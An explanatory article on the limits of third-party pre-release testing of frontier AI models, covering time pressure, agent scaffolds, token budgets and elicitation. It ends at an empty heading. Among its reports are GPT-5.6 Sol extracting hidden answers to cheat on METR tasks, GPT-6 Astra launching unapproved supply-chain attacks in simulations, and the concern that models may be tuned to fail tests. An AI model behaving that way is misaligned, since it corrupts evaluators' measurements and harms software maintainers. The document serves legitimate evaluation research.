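# Limits of third-party AI testing before release: time, agent scaffolds and elicitation effort

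## What outside testers do before a model is released

In pre-deployment third-party evaluation, an organisation other than the developer tests an AI model before its release. It applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. These are language models, programs that learned from very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. They can also operate a computer when other software carries out the commands they write. Developers test their own models too, but outsiders bring specialist knowledge and have less reason to want reassuring results.

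According to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, AI companies for some years justified their releases by arguing that a model that cannot do dangerous things must be safe to release. This argument depends on tests that can reliably detect dangerous abilities. If a test is too short or too clumsy to bring out an ability, the model will appear to lack it.

### Who the testers are and on what terms they work

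Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. One of the best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that mainly measures how well models carry out long software and research tasks on their own. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 after leaving OpenAI. It began as ARC Evals, part of the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Apollo Research tests for deception, especially scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. SecureBio tests models' knowledge of biology, and the security company Irregular tests their hacking ability.

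Governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) tests for chemical and biological misuse, cyberattack and autonomous action, and checks the strength of a model's safeguards. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce. CAISI's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024 and continue under renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NAAIMES (2026) describes a network of ten governments and blocs, including the UK and US, that works on shared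 measurement methods.

Developers mostly give outside testers access voluntarily. NPR found that no law requires a developer to let outsiders test a model, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it. In September 2026 the heads of several large developers pledged at the White House to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but the pledge is not legally binding. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), former METR researcher Lawrence Chan said that because companies share private models by choice, a tester has "to stay on their good side".

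OpenAI's external testers sign non-disclosure agreements and submit their publications to the company for approval, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI offers to pay all of them, though some decline, and no payment depends on the results. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said it had not changed any conclusions because of OpenAI's review. It added that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that the public should therefore not mistake the evaluation for formal oversight.

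### What they look for

Testers cannot watch a model attack a real power grid, so they identify the abilities an attacker or a misbehaving model would need to cause such harm, then write safer tasks that require the same abilities. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance by a developer or regulator, that requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *path to astra* gives one example, the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own rules. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and build working attacks on previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

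Testers judge whether a model meets a description like that by collecting evidence from many smaller tasks, because no single test can settle it. In cybersecurity, a common kind of task is the capture-the-flag challenge, which the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes as one of the institute's main formats. The tester hides a "flag" in a target computer system, and the model has to find it. For example, the target might be a small web server with a faulty login page, and the flag might be a long random string in a file only the administrator may open. To read the file, the model must notice the fault, exploit it and raise its own privileges. A long random string is nearly impossible to guess, and a program can check the answer at once.

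### One test from start to finish

Testers start work before they have access to the model. The AI Security Institute writes and reviews its experiments in advance, including a draft of the report, so that it can run the tests as soon as it gets access.

The developer then provides a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from one point in its training. Until recently, developers often provided the final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The tester usually sends text to the developer's servers and receives text back, and rarely holds a copy of the model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version (the name suggests a model without its guardrails). METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the unedited working that a model writes before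 it acts. A version with fewer safeguards matters for the web-server task because a model that refuses to hack scores zero, however skilled it is.

Next the tester connects the model to an agent scaffold, which is software that gives the model the task, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and controls what happens next. The model needs a scaffold because it only produces text and cannot scan a server on its own. In the example, the model writes a command that lists the services running on the target. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the model's next input. The model then tries something on the login page, and the cycle repeats until it submits a flag or has to stop. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol with a simple scaffold of this kind called ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.

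The model usually has to stop because it has used up its token budget. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of one, and the budget is the number of tokens the model may read or write in one attempt. A model that uses up its budget on the wrong service fails the task, even if it would have found the login fault a few steps later.

Testers run each task several times because the same model will take different routes. In its guidelines, METR (2024) treats scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten on one task as a warning sign that, for example, the instructions may be ambiguous or the software may sometimes crash. Testers also have to decide how to count the attempts. If a real attacker could try repeatedly, it makes sense to record a success when any attempt works, as *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends for tasks such as coding.

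Then someone reads the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and what it got back. This step requires the most judgement. Some failures are spurious, meaning they come from a fixable fault in the setup or a habit of the model that small changes would correct. METR's examples include a scaffold that accidentally cuts off the end of the instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of token budget left. Other failures look real, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical point and there is no obvious fix. METR also describes a middle group, in which a fix for one task would hurt performance on another. For example, an agent told to check every step may find the flag on our server but run out of tokens on a larger network.

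Testers remove such obstacles through elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do, using prompts, tools, better scaffolds, larger budgets or further training. METR gives three reasons for it. First, someone may steal the model or retrain it. Second, once a model is public, many users will try many tricks on it. Third, an outside tester may worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail these particular tasks, which is harder to get away with when the tester is trying to make it succeed.

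A tester who keeps improving the elicitation setup on the same tasks used for scoring may end up with a setup that suits only those tasks. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Barnes said the usual remedy is to remove spurious failures on a set of practice tasks first, then score the model on a separate set. If a spurious failure appears in the scored set, METR's guidelines allow the tester to fix the fault and rerun the task, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success. When METR published these guidelines, it called them informed guesses and had not yet confirmed by experiment that its types of failure are distinct.

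Scoring the web-server task is trivial, because the flag either matches or it doesn't, but summarizing results across many tasks is harder. METR's best-known summary is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* stresses that this length is the time a skilled human needs for the task, not how long the model runs. By METR's standard method, GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.

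Finally, the tester reports to the developer, ideally early enough for the findings to affect the release. The developer may add safeguards or delay the release. It may also go ahead with the release and publish a summary of the findings in the system card, the document that accompanies a new model.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

If a model finds the flag in a capture-the-flag test, it can find flags of that kind, and limits in the scaffold or budget don't weaken that conclusion. But if it fails all ten attempts, it could lack the skill, or the setup could have kept it from using a skill it has.

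One successful run proves that a model is able to break into the server, because the claim is only that some way of running it, within reach of the people testers are worried about, gets the flag. Proving that the model is unable would mean ruling out every such way, and a test tries only one or a handful. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. The elicitation gap is the distance between that score and what the same model could do with better elicitation, and testers cannot tell its size from the score.

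| | The model finds the flag in the test | The model does not find the flag |
|---|---|---|
| **The model is able to break in** | A true finding. The ability is proved. | A miss. The budget ran out, the scaffold cut off the instructions, or the model refused or held back. |
| **The model is unable to break in** | A false alarm. The flag was left in a readable log, or the model had memorised a published solution. | A true negative. The model tried properly and lacked the skill. |

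Testers see whether a model passed or failed a task, and from that they have to infer whether it has the capability being tested. A pass is usually easier to interpret because the transcript records how the model got the flag, the secret string it was asked to find. If the model read the string in a forgotten log file, a careful reader will notice. When a model fails, the transcript can reveal that a particular attempt failed for a silly reason. But even if the transcript shows no such reason, the model might have succeeded with a better scaffold or ten times the budget.

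A success proves the ability only if someone has checked that success. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave the 11.3-hour estimate above. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR regarded neither number as a robust measurement.

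METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-run trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The inference seems reasonable, but the evidence for it came largely from outside the test, and part of it came from OpenAI.

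In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Steph Batalis, a researcher on AI and biology, proposes asking of any such result what the test actually measured and what claims that supports. By this approach, the failed web-server task shows only that this model, with this scaffold and budget, did not get past this login page. A wider claim about hacking would be unsafe, since the AI Security Institute has found that performance varies greatly from one area of cybersecurity to another. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the common flaws in safety reasoning.

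### How time, scaffold and effort limit one another

How much testers can learn from a model's failure at a task therefore depends on how hard they were able to try to get it to succeed. They are limited by the time available, the quality of the scaffold and the effort put into elicitation, including token budgets. A shortage of time makes the other two limits worse.

The AI Security Institute's advance preparation shows where the pressure falls. It can write tasks and scoring rules months ahead. It leaves the final prompts and tool settings out of the advance plan, because those come from experiments with the new model. When the window shrinks, that tuning is what goes, and the model runs in whatever general-purpose scaffold the tester already had. METR's overview of its evaluation resources estimates that a small, experienced team could hopefully carry out its elicitation procedure within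 a month. Testers often get far less; SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. (Anthropic has since given METR standing, employee-level access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.)

Long test attempts take hours, and testers often share a single rate-limited connection to the model, so they soon reach usage caps and cannot run large or thorough tests before the release date, as Axios reported. Computing costs limit testing further. Rate limits can also cause failures that don't reflect the model's ability. METR describes an agent that stalls while waiting for access to the model and finds, when it resumes, that the thing it was working on has expired. Testers in a hurry may not read the transcript closely enough to notice this, and so record the run as a failure of the model.

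A weak first round of tests can also prevent a second. The AI Security Institute has piloted a tiered system in which quick automated tests come first and experts test by hand only if a result is worrying or surprising. This is a sensible way to use limited expert time, but the institute has low confidence that the quick tests reach a model's most advanced abilities, and it lists false negatives at this stage among its open questions. If a model fails the web-server task in the first round because the budget was too small, the low score also means that testers won't retry the task with a larger budget.

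## How much time testers get and what uses it up

### From months to days

Testers had up to six months to examine GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave testers days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says that the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and that the shorter windows applied to both OpenAI's own staff and outside groups. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* noted that OpenAI was testing o3 at the time. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that one current tester called the change "reckless".

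According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*, one of the newspaper's sources also said that testers found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 two months into their work. A one-week test would have ended long before that. But the claim comes from one anonymous person, and testers in 2023 may have spent some of the two months building tests that they now have ready, so finding the same capabilities might take less time today.

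OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, and City AM reports that it pointed to automated tools and to tests on nearly final versions of its models. Automation addresses part of the complaint, since a program can start hundreds of attempts and check every flag overnight. It helps less when someone has to work out why an attempt failed, which takes up much of a tester's time.

In July 2026, fifteen months after the Financial Times report, some testers told Axios that they were getting days instead of the weeks they once had. Lawrence Chan attributed the short windows, the shared connections and the cost of good tests to the fact that developers grant access voluntarily.

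Testers can save time by preparing before they get the model, but preparation has become expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark that used serious, unpublished software flaws. To do this responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

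| Model | Who tested | Time available | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | OpenAI's testers | Up to six months | Financial Times, from unnamed sources |
| o1-preview and o1-mini (2024) | METR | About ten days | Public discussion of METR's results |
| o1 (2024) | US and UK government institutes | "A limited period" | The institutes' joint report |
| o3 (2025) | OpenAI staff and outside groups | Days | Financial Times, from unnamed sources |
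| Frontier models in mid-2026 | Testers who spoke to Axios | Days, for some testers | Axios |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | SecureBio | Four business days | SecureBio's window, as given above |

The six months for GPT-4 seem to cover its whole testing period, while the four business days are the time one organisation had for its own testing, so testing time has probably fallen less steeply than the first and last rows suggest. Even METR's ten days were only about a third of the month it estimates its elicitation procedure takes.

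### What the days go on

US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the forerunners of CAISI and the AI Security Institute, described step by step how they spent their time with OpenAI's o1. The early version they received made mistakes in tool calls and output formatting. A scaffold can run a command only if it can extract the command from the model's text, so a formatting mistake can end an attempt even when the model's approach was right.

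Staff began with a set of practice tasks. They read the results by hand, looked for faults in the setup, and changed the prompts and environments to fix those faults. Then they ran the full set of tests. Some faults remained, so they went back to the practice tasks, made further changes, and ran the full set again. After that, they reviewed the final results and wrote their report.

The second run alone could take up to 40,000 messages from o1 in one part of the cyber testing. The US institute used Cybench, a public collection of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and gave each model ten attempts at each challenge. An attempt that reached 100 messages ended as a failure. Two runs could therefore take up to 80,000 messages. These figures exclude the biology and software tests, as well as the time that experts from the US institute, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure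 Security Agency spent reviewing transcripts.

Reading transcripts is slow because the reader has to find the mistake that mattered. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-4o, METR ran the model ten times on each of 77 tasks (770 attempts) and had trained annotators pick out the most important mistake in 152 of the failures. METR judged that 78 of these mistakes (51%) were spurious and 68 (45%) showed a real limit of the model. It put the other six in a middle group. Assuming a careful reading takes 20 minutes, the 152 transcripts would take about 51 hours, which is more than one person's working week for about a fifth of the attempts.

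A model that fails for a spurious reason might have failed anyway. To check this, METR took ten failed runs in which GPT-4o had suddenly jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning didn't support. Staff wound each run back to the point of the error, sampled several next actions, and continued with the first that avoided the mistake. They repeated this whenever the model made the mistake again. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. Three of the other six failed because the model began repeating itself, often until it ran out of tokens.

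This small experiment covers one kind of error, and METR chose one that it expected to be easy to fix. Still, it shows why testers can't just count the spurious failures and add them to the score. Repairing one fault may expose another, which takes another run and another reading to find. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* warns that such corrections may take a lot of labour and can err in both directions. Testers underestimate the model if they miss a fixable fault and overestimate it if they excuse a real weakness as a fault. A team that has to sort failures in an afternoon will probably make more of both mistakes.

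### METR's ten days with o1-preview

METR's time to test o1-preview ran out while the model's score was still rising. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, along with a smaller model called o1-mini. METR had about ten days with the models before the release. It ran them on two sets of tasks, one for autonomous work and one for AI research and development.

METR found that neither model did better than the best public model it had already evaluated. It also said it could not confidently put an upper bound on what the models could do, because they reasoned and planned well when METR looked closely at their work, a small amount of work on the scaffold had raised their performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

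The improvement took only a few days of human effort. To show that a score is close to a model's limit, testers need to see that further effort no longer helps. METR had seen that it still helped, and had no time to find out how far the improvement would go. After the release, outside developers made o1-preview considerably better at coding by using other scaffolds.

The number of fixable failures is less certain. Public discussion of METR's results for the o1 series put the share of spurious failures at about 70%, but METR uses "spurious" broadly. One METR evaluator estimated that only about half of the spurious failures in earlier models could be fixed with a small amount of effort. If the same proportion held for the o1 series, small fixes would have removed the cause of roughly 35% of all failures. Those attempts would not necessarily all have succeeded after the fixes, as the GPT-4o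 experiment shows, but the score could have been considerably higher.

The comparison with public models is also less reliable than it looks, because METR had already had time to learn how to run the older models but had only days to learn how to run the new ones. US AISI and UK AISI note that in their own comparisons, too, a scaffold may suit some models better than others for reasons that have little to do with underlying ability. So if a new model matches an old one after only ten days of work, it may well be the stronger of the two. Cases like this have led some people to argue for a legal minimum on testing time.

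### How long the computing takes

Even a team that never slept would run into limits on how many tokens it can process. Suppose a tester has 71 tasks, makes five attempts at each, and allows up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The most the tester could use in one pass is

71 × 5 × 50 million = 17.75 billion tokens.

Suppose also that the developer allows 2 million tokens a minute. One pass at full budget would then take 8,875 minutes, or about 6.2 days of continuous use. Halving the limit would double the time.

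| Situation | Total tokens | Days needed |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, every attempt uses its full budget | 17.75 billion | 6.2 |
| The same, followed by one complete rerun | 35.5 billion | 12.3 |
| One pass, attempts use a fifth of the budget on average | 3.55 billion | 1.2 |
| One pass at full budget, three testers share the limit equally | 17.75 billion | 18.5 |

Most attempts end before using up the budget, because the model succeeds or gives up, so the first row is an upper limit. But the hard tasks tend to use the most tokens, and they matter most when a tester wants to know whether a model is dangerous.

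In a simple scaffold, a single attempt at a task can use up a budget of 50 million tokens, because the model gets the whole record of its earlier steps each time it takes a new one. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second, and so on. After *n* steps it has read 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in all, which passes 50 million at about 316 steps. An attempt of a few hundred steps is ordinary for a task that would take a skilled person a day. Some scaffolds use fewer tokens by cutting out the middle of a long record, and developers may count repeated text differently towards their limits.

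In four full days at 2 million tokens a minute, this tester can use 11.5 billion tokens, or 65% of what a single pass at full budget needs. If the tester wants to fix faults and rerun everything once, as the two institutes did with o1, it has to cut the budget from 50 million to about 16 million tokens per attempt. It could instead drop tasks or make fewer attempts at each, but any of these cuts weakens the test.

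Staff also can't do all of their diagnosis during these runs. They can read transcripts while other attempts are still going, but they should fix the faults they know about before starting the final pass. A fault noticed on the third day of a four-day window will probably stay in the results.

### Testing a model that is still changing

A developer can give testers more days by letting them start earlier, but the model they get will be less finished. METR, for example, tested a checkpoint of o1 that came before the released version. US AISI and UK AISI noted that a version of o1 with better tool use might do better on many of their tests, and they made no claims about versions other than the one they tested.

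This makes the two institutes' results hard to interpret. On Cybench, o1 solved 45% of the challenges in at least one of ten attempts, against 35% for the best comparison model. But on the UK institute's own "technical non-expert" challenges, o1 solved 79% and the best comparison model solved 90%. At the next level up, "cybersecurity apprentice", both solved 46%. o1 may have been weaker at some easy challenges, or its trouble with tools may have made it fail a few tasks that it would otherwise have solved. The institutes' error bars don't show which explanation is right, because they leave out how much the results would change with a different scaffold.

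OpenAI's own tests had the same problem. thezvi's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as Roon, as writing that the released o1 should be better than the checkpoint behind some of its published benchmark scores. Readers could easily have thought the scores described the released product. This also weakens OpenAI's later reply to the Financial Times. Tests on nearly final models are useful if the last changes are small, which someone has to check.

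In a more recent case, the AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Tech Jack Solutions reports that the earlier checkpoint finished the attack in three of ten attempts in April 2026 and the later one in about six of ten, though its writer could not check the figures against the institute's own page. The later results also included about three completions in ten attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no frontier model had completed before.

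The rise from three to six successes is weak evidence of improvement because each checkpoint had only ten attempts. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded in total, chance would still produce a gap of at least three in about 37% of cases. The completions of Cooling Tower are stronger evidence because it had not been completed before. If testers had stopped at the first checkpoint, their report would have described a model that was out of date within weeks.

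Testers therefore face a choice between a month with an early checkpoint and a few days with the final one. The month gives them time to improve the scaffold, but some of the faults they fix may disappear from the final model anyway, and it may have new abilities that they never test. Testing only the final checkpoint avoids this mismatch but leaves little time for repairs. Testers can compromise by doing most of the work on an early version and repeating the most important tests on the final one. This works only if the developer sends the final version early enough, and the calculation above suggests that even a repeat may take days.

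### Tests that cannot fit

Some questions would take months to answer even with unlimited computing. One of the most important is whether a model helps an untrained person do dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet and language models (77 people) or the internet without language models (76 people).

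The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Their tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The three main tasks were to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus. Participants received safety training and a session on how to use language models, but no instructions for the experiments, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Developers had switched off the models' safety classifiers, so refusals by these filters could not explain poor results.

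Four people in the language-model group (5.2%) completed all three main tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference too small to mean anything. The language-model group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with language models also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results in a statistical model after the trial and estimated that language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

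The eight-week trial with 153 people still left a lot of uncertainty, mainly because only nine finished the main sequence. A shorter trial would have been close to useless. To pass the cell task, participants had to keep cells healthy through three transfers to fresh containers, and more computing power can't make cells grow faster. The language-model group succeeded at this task about six days sooner than the internet group, a difference longer than SecureBio's entire time with GPT-6 Astra.

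Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. A developer would have to wait most of a year to use a trial like this in deciding whether to release the model under test. The results can still help the developer judge how much to worry about the next generation of models, or how far to trust cheaper tests.

Testers with only a few days have to rely on substitutes such as written questions about laboratory methods. Language models already do better than experts on some of these tests, but novices in the trial gained little from using the models. The novices often struggled to get accurate answers, especially in the DNA task, where the models frequently suggested wrong sequences and materials. In this case, the quick test would have overstated the danger from a novice. The trial doesn't show that this also holds for trained biologists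 or for the stronger models that came later.

### When the findings arrive

Writing a report also takes time, and it can come out after the model it describes. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), published the same day, says that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within the limits of its task. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

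On 28 September, 25 days later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a report on Astra. It found that Astra carried out unapproved supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people build into their own products. AISI's finding and OpenAI's can both be true, because they come from different tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* says that OpenAI's results support the claim that Astra behaved better in the settings OpenAI tested, but don't show that it will respect limits everywhere.

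A developer may receive testers' findings before their report is published. With o1, the US and UK institutes gave OpenAI their initial findings before the release and published their report about two weeks after it. OpenAI probably knew the main result for Astra before the release too. Socket described the UK simulation before the institute published its report, alongside figures that match those in OpenAI's system card. OpenAI's list of later changes to the card, which runs to 29 September, includes no added findings from the institute. This evidence is indirect and doesn't show when OpenAI first heard the result or how much of the final analysis it had by then.

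The delay did affect everyone else. A company that began using Astra in the first week of September had to make that decision more than three weeks before it could read the institute's full account.

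## How the agent scaffold changes the score

Changing the agent scaffold can greatly change the score, even when the model, tasks and time limit stay the same. In some experiments a new scaffold changed the score by around 30 percentage points or more, while in others it made almost no difference. Testers with a week of access need to know which to expect, because every day they spend on the scaffold leaves one less day for the final run.

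### What a scaffold controls

Researchers often call a scaffold a harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of models on medical tasks, divides it into three procedures. *C* selects the instructions, tool descriptions and history to show the model, *U* carries out the model's response and updates the state of the task, and *T* decides when the attempt ends. By this definition, an agent is one model combined with one scaffold, and the score measures the two together.

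Each procedure can cause spurious failures. In the web-server task, for example, *C* might cut the line of scan output that showed the login page.

METR used ReAct for GPT-5.6 Sol, a simple loop with no separate step for planning or checking. The version in *inspect_ai.agent*, part of UK AISI's open-source testing software Inspect, runs until the model submits an answer. The model gets one submission by default, but a tester can allow more.

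METR also uses a more elaborate scaffold called Triframe, which it first built for o1-preview. Before every action, one copy of the model gives advice on strategy, several copies propose possible actions, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated action.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested two designs that rely more on planning. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without tools, then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out. In Planner-Actor-Rater, a planner divides the task into parts, an actor does each part with tools, and a rater reviews progress and either asks for changes or declares the task finished.

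Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are commercial coding products with their own scaffolds. According to METR, Codex is a simple loop much like ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code's main loop is also simple, but the model can start helper agents to search code or plan the next steps. Both products use much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds, and these include instructions to keep a to-do list. Each developer has tuned its product for its own models.

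### One task in two scaffolds

Suppose the login page in the web-server task locks visitors out after ten requests. In ReAct, the model finds the page, gets an error message that suggests a fault, and generates ten inputs that might exploit it. It writes a script that sends all ten but doesn't print the server's replies, so the model uses up its requests without seeing any results. The attempt fails because ReAct runs each action without checking it first.

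METR observed Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code on a task that allowed a limited number of queries to a function. In several runs, the model used most of its queries through an automated script but failed to print the results.

In Triframe, the advisor might point out at this step that requests are scarce. One actor might then propose the same script, another might propose sending a single input and reading the reply, and a third might propose reading the page's source code first. If the raters notice that the script discards its results, the scaffold runs one of the other actions, and the model keeps most of its requests.

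Such small corrections add up over a long task. If the model has a 3% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, its chance of getting through 40 steps is 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%. If the raters catch two thirds of these mistakes, the chance of a fatal mistake per step falls to 1%, and the chance of getting through 40 steps rises to about 67%. The model's score more than doubles without any added knowledge of hacking.

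Triframe can also fail a task that ReAct would finish, because each action uses more tokens. Suppose one advisor, three actors and two raters all read the whole record before every action, which is six times as much reading as in ReAct. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, a 50-million-token budget would last about 316 steps in ReAct but only about 129 in Triframe. The raters and actors also use the same model, so if training didn't teach it about this type of login fault, voting won't help because every proposal will miss the fault.

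### Experiments that found large effects

The scaffold changed how an early version of o1 ranked in METR's tests, according to the o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024). With a simple scaffold, o1 appeared to do worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best public model on METR's tasks. After METR adapted the scaffold, partly by having o1 choose among six options at each step, o1 did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about as well as people who had two hours for each task.

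The comparison favoured o1, which had an adapted scaffold while Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed in the simple one. METR later estimated the 50% time horizon of o1 with extra elicitation at about 39 minutes, with an interval from 18 to 82 minutes. Its estimate for a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a scaffold much like ReAct, was about 29 minutes, well inside that interval, so it is unclear which model was stronger. It is much clearer that the simple scaffold understated o1's ability. Even in the adapted scaffold, o1 had many failures in which it used its tools incorrectly, and METR didn't know which tool formats OpenAI had used to train it.

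Apollo Research found a similarly important gap on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults that a model has to fix. Starace reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. Apollo's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) defines low elicitation as a simple scaffold that Apollo had not optimised, and high elicitation as the best published score. The 29-point gap is therefore between one team's modest effort and the best result from many teams, some of which may also have used more computing power on each task.

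Apollo used such scores to forecast when models would solve 90% of SWE-bench Verified. Its central estimates were March 2026 with the best scaffolds and January 2028 with simple ones. It also predicted that a model with a simple scaffold would reach 54% by January 2026, which proved much too low. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with a scaffold of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% with a far more elaborate one. Apollo had warned that its forecasts might be too cautious because they took little account of models that reason at length before acting.

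A gap between scaffolds remained on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of coding tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on it with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code.

#### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace ran a more controlled comparison using GAIA, a set of questions that require an assistant to search the web, read files and reason in several steps. Five models answered 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2). Each model tried every question three times with each of three scaffolds (ReAct, Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor).

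The scaffold had the largest effect on Claude Opus 4.7 at Level 2, where it answered 56% of questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater. The table gives the percentage-point gap between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds.

| Model | Gap at Level 1 | Gap at Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
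| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the three Claude models, listed from weakest to strongest, the prediction held for the easier questions but not for the harder ones. The smallest gaps in the table mean little, because the best of three scores would exceed the worst by chance alone.

The 28-point gap also depends on Starace's decision to leave out the many Claude runs that a software fault cut short. Counting them as wrong answers reduces the gap for Opus at Level 2 to 14 points. Leaving them out seems fairer, since the fault had nothing to do with the model's ability. But the fault occurred when the model fetched web pages, so the remaining runs may not be typical.

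Unequal tools are a more serious problem. The ReAct agent had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. In Starace's statistical model, Planner-Actor-Rater multiplied Opus's odds of a correct answer by about 3.3 compared with ReAct, and planner-then-executor multiplied them by about 3.6. These two scaffolds organise the work quite differently but have the same tools, so the tools may explain much of their advantage over ReAct.

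Differences in tools don't explain all of the variation in scores between scaffolds. Planning helped Gemini, which scored 86% at Level 2 with planner-then-executor and 75% with Planner-Actor-Rater, using the same tools in both. But it badly hurt Haiku, which got only 23% of the easier questions right with planner-then-executor, about half its best score.

Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode, in which they think at length before acting. A written plan may partly replace this reasoning, so the gaps might be smaller with reasoning on. Half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were incomplete, although 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished.

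Starace's baseline, a ReAct agent, was the unmodified default GAIA agent from a public package that accompanies Inspect. A tester short of time might well run this same agent and report 56% for Opus.

#### GPT-6 Astra and the games it forgot

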